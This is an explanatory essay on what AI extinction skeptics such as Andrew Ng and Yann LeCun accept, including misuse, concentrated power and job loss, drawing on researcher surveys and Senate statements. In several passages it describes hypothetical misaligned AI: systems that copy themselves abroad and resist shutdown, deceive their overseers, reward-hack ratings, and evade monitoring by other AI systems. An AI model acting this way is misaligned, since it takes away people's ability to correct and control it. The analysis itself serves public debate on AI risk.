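# What AI extinction skeptics accept: misuse, concentrated power and present harms

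## The dispute, the kinds of risk, and what counts as a partial concession

Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, or permanently deprive humanity of power over its own future. Some of the field's best-known figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, regard this as a real possibility. Others of comparable standing, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, have thought it too remote or too poorly specified to guide research or law. People who reject the idea of human extinction or takeover by AI, or consider it very unlikely, are usually called "skeptics". The name is partly misleading, because most of them do think AI can be dangerous. They worry about people using it for fraud or weapons, about false information and discriminatory software, and about the handful of companies that own the most powerful systems.

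Someone who accepts one class of serious AI risk but rejects loss of control makes a partial concession. People who fear extinction have often treated this as a chance to persuade the skeptic. They reason that a critic who grants that AI could help a terrorist make a virus may be partway to granting that AI could do harm without the terrorist. An extension argument is an attempt to persuade a skeptic of the risk of loss of control by starting from a risk the skeptic accepts.

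The word "concession" suggests that skeptics gave ground to a persuader, but these concerns often came before the best-known extinction warnings. In 2019, four years before those warnings, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the top machine learning conferences and found them overwhelmingly opposed to other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) lists existential risk, economic inequality, and oppression and discrimination together as harms then in public discussion. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who hold that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, had published on bias in large language models by 2021, before anyone was pressing them to concede such harms.

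### Kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system that works as they want it to. For example, a gang might clone a woman's voice and phone her parents for ransom. Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or could cause with their present abilities, and they are often unintended. A hiring program might mark down women because it was trained on the decisions of managers who did so. Power concentration means that a few companies, states or people control AI and, through it, wealth, information or government. If two firms owned the only software able to run a country's hospitals, they could dictate terms to its health ministry.

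A misaligned AI system has aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. Suppose a company trains a tutoring program on students' ratings, and the program learns to praise wrong answers because praise earns better ratings. That program is misaligned, but a teacher can notice the problem and switch it off. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse. For example, a program might copy itself onto computers abroad and keep trading shares after its owner has tried to shut it down. A loss-of-control incident is a real but limited event in which AI agents go beyond what their operators authorized.

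Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe whether a terrorist had designed it with a chatbot's help or an AI system had released it unprompted. The term describes how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause, so it overlaps with the other classes of risk. It could apply to misuse, for example, but not to a loss-of-control incident that did trivial harm.

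Public debate often conflates the cause of a catastrophe with its size. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" to cover several routes to catastrophe, from bad actors who weaponize AI to systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown. Researchers trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability a person assigns to such an outcome. Two people who both answer 10 percent may have different events in mind, and one of them may assign no probability to loss of control.

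### Four grades of agreement

Accepting a risk can mean at least four things. A person may grant that the risk exists, that it could be catastrophic, that it deserves priority over other problems, or that a given remedy is the right one.

Two hypothetical biologists, Ruth and Omar, have both watched a chatbot give competent advice on growing viruses. They agree that somebody could use such a system to make a weapon. Ruth thinks the result could be a pandemic that kills millions, while Omar expects a failed plot or at worst a local outbreak, because he thinks attackers lack skilled hands and a good laboratory. Ruth would put the problem ahead of everything else in AI policy. Omar would rather spend the money on fixing hospital software that misreads scans, because it is injuring patients this year. Ruth also wants a law against publishing the parameters of powerful models, but Omar thinks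 this would give four companies control of medicine's best tools. He would rather require firms that sell custom DNA to check who is buying.

A reporter could truthfully write that Ruth and Omar both warn about AI and bioweapons, even though they agree only that the risk exists. The four grades don't form a strict sequence, since Ruth might gladly support Omar's DNA checks while still disagreeing with him about the size of the danger. Their whole argument is about misuse, and neither has yet addressed whether an AI system could act against the people who run it.

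### Three public moments

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The institute soon clarified in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not imply a pause on all AI research or on products already for sale. Signing still meant supporting a specific remedy, so a researcher who shared every fear in the letter could refuse to sign because they thought a six-month pause would be useless or harmful.

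The next appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on May 30, 2023, and proposed no remedy. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it meant agreeing that the risk exists, is catastrophic and deserves priority. It doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared only engineered plagues could have signed in good conscience.

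Backers of the AI extinction statement did not dispute the dangers that skeptics list. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and said that industry and governments must "also" confront the threat to human existence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Much of the preamble explained that people found it hard to talk about the most severe risks.

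That difficulty had largely gone by the autumn of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. His complaint, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, was that companies were not acting responsibly with a technology that might elude human control. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was promoting the company's product.

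Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying much the same thing for years. This occasion was different partly because of who agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios reported that he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "a not unreasonable estimate".

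Paul Christiano's statement is more telling because his view had changed. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. As he took up a safety role at OpenAI, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

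Christiano names loss of control as the cause, which the 2023 sentence does not do. The September wave contained little about remedies. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people should do. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, but a person could believe everything Coxon wrote and still oppose a ban.

### How common the position is

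The views of prominent people are poor evidence of what a whole field thinks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to find out, a survey by a team at University College London. The team emailed researchers with recent AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and asked them one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse with 10, misinformation with 9 and jobs with 7. Existential risk drew 3 percent.

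In this survey, "malicious use" means deliberate harm, while "misuse" covers any incorrect or inappropriate use, including honest mistakes. Karanam, the main coder, recalls in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said who would misuse AI or how. Worries about the systems themselves also fell into several categories. Another 4 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1 percent concerned the gradual disempowerment of humans. Together with existential risk, these make up at most about 8 percent of answers, since one answer could be counted in up to three categories. Concentration of power came up in 4 percent.

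One respondent stated the partial concession almost in full, saying they were "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about armies, criminals and profit-hungry corporations with much stupider systems. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned some problem with how people use AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. The figure is a good measure of how many researchers name extinction as their top concern, but it does not measure how many think the risk is real. A researcher who regards a flood of false information as certain and extinction as a one-in-twenty chance may write "misinformation", and so may one who regards extinction as impossible. Their answers would look the same in the data. If every respondent resembled the first researcher, existential risk would score zero even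 though everyone took it seriously.

The answers also varied with what respondents expected of AI. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it was not inevitable. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) cautions that the fieldwork dates from the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody has repeated the question since AI systems became much more capable.

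AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had surveyed a different population. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading venues to estimate the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| | O’Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
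|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | June 20 to July 22, 2024 | October 5 to 24, 2023 |
| Invited | 99,516 authors of preprints | 20,066 authors at six venues |
| Responses | 4,260 (3,718 to the open question) | 2,778 (random subsets for most questions) |
| Payment | none | $50 |
| What they asked | greatest single worry | probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Result | 3% named existential risk | median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

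Respondents' estimates varied with the wording of the question. Those who saw the general version gave a median of 5 percent, while those who saw a version that specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause gave a median of 10 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction this way cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Respondents evidently had no settled figure in mind, and a vivid mechanism raised their estimates.

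Other questions in the same survey bear more directly on partial concessions. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Deepfakes and other false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86 percent of respondents, the highest share, and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses drew it from 73 percent. Every scenario drew that level of concern from more than 30 percent, including the one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. Many researchers evidently have both kinds of worry, which a question about only their greatest worry would not show.

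Respondents also read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable system may do exactly what a person asked for and still miss what they meant, a problem known as misalignment. About 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

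An older poll cited in the same paper shows outright rejection more clearly. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. The poll comes closest to a count of skeptics, though it covers one subfield and predates the warnings of 2023.

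Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects much of the sharp criticism of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American scientific society, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many came from a "doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. He called such vague notions a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has taken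 grants from funders in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made preventing extinction from AI one of its main causes.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has answered most of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have chosen to reply because of the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, which makes it hard to blame the result on people who were already worried. Dietterich's point about assumptions holds for the question on the long-run effects of human-level AI, but the three questions about extinction contain no such assumption. Van Erven's complaint still stands, because no version of the questions specified what sequence of events to judge. Grace also concedes that nobody can tell how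 much of the 5 percent is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment or something else very bad.

She also argues that her sample is better because its response rate was 15 percent, against 4 percent for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6 percent, but that is the share of invited people who opened the questionnaire. About 4 percent gave an answer that the team analyzed. In both surveys, most of the people invited did not respond. Neither team tested how well respondents knew the safety literature's main ideas, which a smaller survey of 111 experts later did.

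The surveys make it likely that nearly all researchers worry about what people do with AI and usually put that worry first, while their views on loss of control range from dismissal to alarm, with many giving it a low but far from negligible probability. The surveys do not show how many researchers are skeptics who make a partial concession, because neither team published how many people both rated misuse a serious concern and put extinction near zero.

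More recent forecasts show a similar gap between accepting harm and expecting catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates that a panel of AI experts gave between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 70 percent. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Those two figures cover both deliberate attacks and runaway systems.

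## Andrew Ng: a skeptic who asked to be persuaded

Andrew Ng publicly asked for someone to explain how AI could cause human extinction, talked to people who believed it could, and then published his conclusion. He helped start the deep learning group Google Brain and the online course company Coursera. Readers can follow both the attempt to persuade him and the risks he accepts as real over several years in his regular letters for *The Batch*, an AI newsletter.

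His best-known remark on the subject dates from 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu and a reporter asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he did not work on stopping AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated hundreds of years from now, but nobody could work on that problem productively yet. Ng said he saw no path to evil AI from the software that he and his colleagues were building, though he did not call it impossible. To show how far AI had to go, he pointed out that translation programs trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world still translated far worse than people.

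The Mars comparison depends on how far off highly capable AI is. Nobody could see that in 2015, whereas anyone can see that Mars is empty, and Ng himself said "I don't know" as he guessed at hundreds or thousands of years. Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who fear extinction from AI gather, objected under the post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI"). They argued that being unsure when a danger will arrive is no reason to think there is enough time. By March 2026, Ng expected AI of human breadth within decades, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). That is much sooner than his earlier guess, though the two are not strictly comparable because the earlier one was about AI turning evil. Even so, the Mars comparison is much weaker on a timescale of decades, since people plan pensions and power stations that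 far ahead.

Ng already had a nearer-term worry, telling Splinter that smart machines might displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that a year later he repeated the Mars line and again predicted that AI would take people's jobs. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious issue of job displacement. This was an early version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

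### The invitation

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 troubled Ng because he respected some of its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. A week later, in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did accept the risks of bias, unfairness, inaccurate output, job displacement and concentration of power. He said he was more worried about job displacement than was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had just published an essay on the benefits of AI. Ng also felt an "ethical responsibility" to keep an open mind. He asked readers whom he should talk to and promised to report what he learned.

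That June he recorded a conversation with Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, the two agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus on risk like the one climate scientists have on global warming. Hinton wanted one because, while researchers disagree, anyone can pick the expert who suits their agenda. The two also discussed whether chatbots understand what they say. Hinton thought they do, because a model predicts the next word through complex interactions among features it has learned, much as he believes a brain does. He hoped settling this question would help researchers agree on the risks.

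They had agreed on what the field should discuss, but Ng still opposed a pause in AI development and saw no path to extinction. Even full agreement about AI's understanding might not have changed his position, because a system that understands people well could be better at doing what they want or at deceiving them.

People on LessWrong discussed whom Ng should meet. One commenter suggested Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The commenter assumed Stuart Russell was the wrong choice, since otherwise "the job would already be over".

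The discussion also produced a plan for an extension argument, which would start from misuse and gradually remove the human malice. In the first case, a person orders a capable AI agent to destroy humanity. Someone had already given that order to AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals on its own. In the second, a person tells an AI to help humanity, with disastrous results because human values are complicated and hard to specify. In the third, a person gives a harmless order such as "fix this code" to a system that adopts dangerous goals along the way. The commenter thought most people would need only the first two cases.

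### The verdict

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), from the newsletter's Halloween issue, Ng wrote that he had sought out people who worried about extinction to learn how they thought it could happen. Their examples included a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon and an AI system inadvertently driving humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species without being aware of it. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and said they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and wipe us out.

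The letter is weak evidence about how good the arguments are. Ng named none of the people he consulted and summarized their reasoning in one sentence, so readers can't tell whether he heard the strongest case or left out some of what he heard. He gave more space to the harm that fear was doing, such as discouraging high school students from careers in AI, and to the money and attention that frightening claims can bring.

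The bioweapon argument is about misuse. Ng agreed that people could use AI for bad ends, but he doubted that it would help them much with a bioweapon. Five weeks later, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared a chatbot's help with its advice on winning an Olympic medal. The advice may be sound, but winning is still very hard, and so is the laboratory work needed to make a weapon. Most of the biologists he had asked seemed to agree. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would produce new cures cheaply and quickly before a poor terrorist group could create a dangerous organism. The prospect of that warning is less reassuring if copying a known pathogen takes less skill than inventing a drug.

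The argument from inadvertence does concern loss of control. But Ng's version doesn't explain why a powerful AI system would have aims that disregard people, so his complaint that it is vague is fair. People who fear extinction usually explain such aims as misalignment. The hypothetical tutoring program that learns to praise wrong answers is a small example, and they argue that the same kind of fault would be far harder to notice or reverse in a system that ran laboratories and factories. Ng knew this argument by December at the latest, because his Senate statement describes an AI that decides to wipe out humanity when someone asks it to reduce carbon emissions.

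### Is it fair to ask for a specific path?

There are good reasons for Ng's demand. A government can't guard against a danger that nobody can describe, and years without a catastrophe can't refute a claim that one might somehow happen someday. Ng also urged the Senate to fund technical agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write out the steps of each feared catastrophe and estimate its probability. Officials could then look for places to block it.

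People on the other side reply that their worry does not depend on any one route. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described his research as asking how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. A club tennis player can be confident of losing to a professional without knowing how any single point will go, so the fact that nobody can name the winning shots in advance should not reassure the player.

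But this answer applies only if an AI system is much more capable than people and is also trying to get something they don't want it to have. Both conditions are in dispute, so anyone who predicts extinction should explain what in training would produce such aims, why tests would miss them, and what would stop people from switching the system off. They don't have to predict which weapon the system would use. Ng doesn't distinguish between these two requests when he complains about vagueness.

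A demand for detail can also leave persuaders without a good answer. A skeptic can call their case vague if they give no scenario. But each detail they add makes that exact scenario less likely, so a skeptic can multiply the probabilities of its steps and get a tiny number. A better estimate would add up the probabilities of many possible routes or use only the broad steps that all of them share.

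Ng's remark about aliens also doesn't address the disagreement, which was about how likely extinction was, not whether he could prove it impossible. Companies are working hard to make AI more capable, while no one is trying to bring hostile aliens to Earth.

### One in 10 million

In his Senate statement Ng did put a number on the risk. The forum met on December 6, 2023, and he used it to demonstrate the method he wanted the agencies to adopt. He broke an AI takeover that ends in extinction within a hundred years into three steps and estimated each:

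- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1 percent.
- Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 percent.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through access to nuclear weapons or by manipulating the people who control them: less than 1 percent.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million. Ng noted that if the risk stayed the same every century, this scenario would cause an extinction about once in a billion years on average. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, but said he still believed the risk was "vanishingly small." The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 5 percent, is 500,000 times as high, though that question was broader and also covered permanent disempowerment.

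Multiplying the three figures is valid only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a leading AI system has turned against humanity despite its makers' tests. Other leading systems may come from similar training and share the flaw, and the rogue system has strong reason to hide. If it evades them all, it has already shown some of the skill it needs to obtain a weapon. Someone who accepted this reasoning might put the steps at 10, 30 and 30 percent, which gives 0.9 percent, or 90,000 times Ng's result. Those figures are no better grounded than his, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on judgments that nobody has measured.

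Ng defended his lowest figure, 0.1 percent, by saying that today's advanced systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But a system could know what people want without caring about it, as a fraudster does with his victims. Whether training makes AI systems care about human wishes is a central question in the dispute over misalignment, and Ng's argument doesn't address it. His argument also relies on present systems, although his estimate covers a century. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, reminded the same forum that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

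Ng and his opponents also reasoned from different precedents. He compared AI with electricity and argued that regulating large models makes as much sense as regulating powerful motors, since the danger lies in what people build with them. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects people to lose control of very capable AI, rejected that kind of comparison at the forum. He argued that general AI systems will be different and that the playbook of the last fifty years won't work for them (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Because a motor has no aims, someone who reasons from motors will tend to find only the risks of misuse and accidents.

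Ng made a stronger point when he argued, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people overestimate the chance of disasters they can picture. The AI Impacts results fit this, since respondents gave a higher probability when the question named loss of control as the cause. A vivid path to extinction, of the sort Ng asked for, could therefore persuade people just because it is easy to picture.

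### From arguments to motives

By the next Halloween, Ng was more interested in why well-informed people made these arguments than in whether the arguments were sound. He published *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024) shortly after the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill he had opposed. He wrote that some companies wanted rules that would burden open-source rivals, and that some entrepreneurs used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. He also described how a researcher can make a mild warning, receive attention and praise, gradually become more alarmist, and then feel bound to stay consistent with those public statements.

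The same pressure could act on Ng, who had been telling the Mars joke since 2015. He conceded in the letter that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance carry more weight. Commercial motive doesn't easily explain Hinton's warnings, because he left Google before he began them. He also publicly disputed Ng's claim that large companies were stoking the fear (SiliconANGLE, 2023). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Commercial interest can't account for most of the fear, though none of this shows that the fear is correct.

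In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), Ng said he respected the intellectual honesty of people who really fear extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He directed his criticism at organizations that test which messages will turn the public against AI and then spread the ones that work.

### How the list of accepted risks changed

Ng became less worried about job losses. In the March 2026 letter he still called job loss a real problem and individual losses tragic, but he thought businesses had inflated the fear by blaming AI for layoffs that followed overhiring during the pandemic. He went further in another letter, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* (2026), which opens, "There will be no AI jobpocalypse." He pointed out that hiring of software engineers remained strong even though AI tools had affected them more than anyone else, and that US unemployment was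 4.3 percent. According to The AI Wire's summary of an August interview, *Andrew Ng* (2026), he argued that AI can do roughly 30 to 40 percent of many jobs, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

Ng still accepts that AI displaces some workers, but he no longer treats this as a coming disaster or as the bigger worry, as he did in 2015. His data count against mass unemployment so far, but they are weaker evidence about the future or about particular occupations, which can shrink while the national unemployment rate stays low. In 2017 he complained that talk of evil AI was covering up job displacement, but by 2026 he described both fears as stories that AI labs have an incentive to tell because they make the technology sound powerful.

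Over the same period he came to take cyberattacks more seriously. In 2023 he told the Senate that AI would generally favor defenders, who could find and patch their own weaknesses, but he acknowledged "one realistic risk", that a hostile state with advanced AI might attack a regional bank without it. Then Anthropic built Mythos, which Ng called a significant step forward in finding vulnerabilities in code. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (June 2026), he wrote that there was now "actually a legitimate risk" while defenders caught up.

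His reasoning had barely changed since 2023, but a working system had turned his hypothetical case into a current problem, and he accepted a remedy for it. A White House executive order lets leading AI companies voluntarily share their models with the government and work with it on cybersecurity. He called the order a reasonable compromise, though a close call. In 2023 he had wanted governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone, so supporting even a voluntary arrangement that covers models was a real change in his position. That change didn't extend to loss of control. In the same letter he described human extinction from AI as a science-fiction narrative that lobbyists had used to seek burdensome rules.

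His worry about concentrated power became more specific that month. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, with restrictions on using it to build competing language models. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later. The government lifted its order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Ng objected to both Anthropic's limits on rival developers and the export controls, and he predicted that other countries would now have a stronger incentive to invest in alternatives such as open source. He thought some of the model's safeguards, such as those against hacking and bioweapons, were well justified. But a person who fears loss of control may want companies or governments to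 be able to withhold a powerful model. Ng saw that ability as a danger in itself, so a risk that both sides accept pushed him further from the remedies the other side tends to favor.

Ng had also written earlier in 2026 that fears of extinction had lost their force. Jacob Coxon's resignation post revived them in September. In a Bloomberg TV interview that month, Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that The Next Web's own reporting on the wave of posts found that people were imitating each other, not coordinating. She also compared the interview with his Senate statement and found that the wording had "barely moved" in three years.

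## Yann LeCun: the danger is who controls AI

Yann LeCun, like Ng, objects when companies and governments withhold powerful AI models, and he argues more fully that this is dangerous. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and later founded AMI Labs, which builds AI to predict what happens in the physical world. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he doesn't fear an AI takeover, but he thinks democracy will be in trouble if a few companies run everyone's AI assistants.

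### The argument from concentrated power

LeCun made this argument twice in June 2026, in a speech at the United Nations and at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) covers the UN speech. He predicts that AI will soon mediate nearly everything people do with digital information, so someone who now skims ten search results will read one answer. At VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he added that every model has implicit biases, as every newspaper does. Readers can cope with a biased newspaper by picking up a different one. But most countries lack the money or the specialists to build a leading model, so a few companies on the American West Coast and in China could supply everyone's assistants. LeCun told the UN audience that this would be "very dangerous" for cultural and linguistic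 diversity, democracy and human rights.

LeCun's remedy is open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and change them. A university in Morocco could train such a model further on Moroccan texts and offer its own assistant. LeCun therefore regards publishing a model as a safety measure, and he endorsed that view in 2023 by signing a public statement on openness.

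He also promotes Project Tapestry, a plan for many countries to train one model together. It uses federated learning (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Each partner trains a copy of the shared model on its own archives and sends back only the parameters, which the project merges into the next shared version. A country could contribute its literature and records without handing the documents to anyone.

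The weak point is that somebody has to pay for the open model. LeCun told the VivaTech audience that Meta's leaders argued every week over whether to publish Llama 2, until Mark Zuckerberg decided to do it. Meta has since become much less open, and Chinese labs now make the best open models, so a few companies still decide what everyone else can adapt. Tapestry could change this, but when the interviewer asked when that would happen, LeCun pointed to separate national models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India.

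People who fear loss of control could extend LeCun's prediction to AI systems themselves. If nearly all information reaches people through AI, a system with aims of its own could mislead the public as effectively as a company with an agenda. LeCun expects the agendas to come from the system's owners, so he doesn't draw that conclusion.

His remedy puts him in conflict with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei told the Senate on July 25, 2023, that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but can do none of this once it releases the model openly. On November 22, 2026, LeCun reposted a video of that testimony. He accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers for seven years to outlaw open models and keep control for himself, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026).

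LeCun traced the habit to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Amodei was its vice president for research. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to flood the internet with fake news. Researchers at Cornell later tested how credible the model's writing was on a ten-point scale. According to 观察者网, the full version scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so holding back the full model had achieved little. LeCun is right that this alarm was overdone, but the example doesn't answer Amodei's point that nobody can withdraw an open model if it turns out to be dangerous.

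The claim that Amodei wants to outlaw open models is also too strong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that he published a formal position opposing bans in July 2026. He does want mandatory safety testing, export controls on chips, and action against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. LeCun could fairly object that small developers can't afford mandatory tests, but he would then be objecting to the burden of regulation rather than to a ban.

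The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave LeCun a better example of the kind of dependence he warns about. Within days, one government and one company had taken a leading AI system away from the whole world. He compared the order to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

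### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun has repeatedly and bluntly dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. He argued the same side in the Munk Debate that month. While still at Meta, he told The Wall Street Journal that such fears were "complete B.S.", according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. He has also said people should build something smarter than a house cat before they worry about superintelligence.

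In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He is confident that they won't cause human extinction because of how he expects people to build them and the goals he expects them to have.

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*). In an interview that year for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that humans want to dominate each other because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are also clever but live mostly alone, have no such desire. He added that the most intelligent people are mostly not the ones who want to lead. In a social media post, he compared future AI systems to a politician's staff,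 who are often smarter than their boss but don't want the boss's job.

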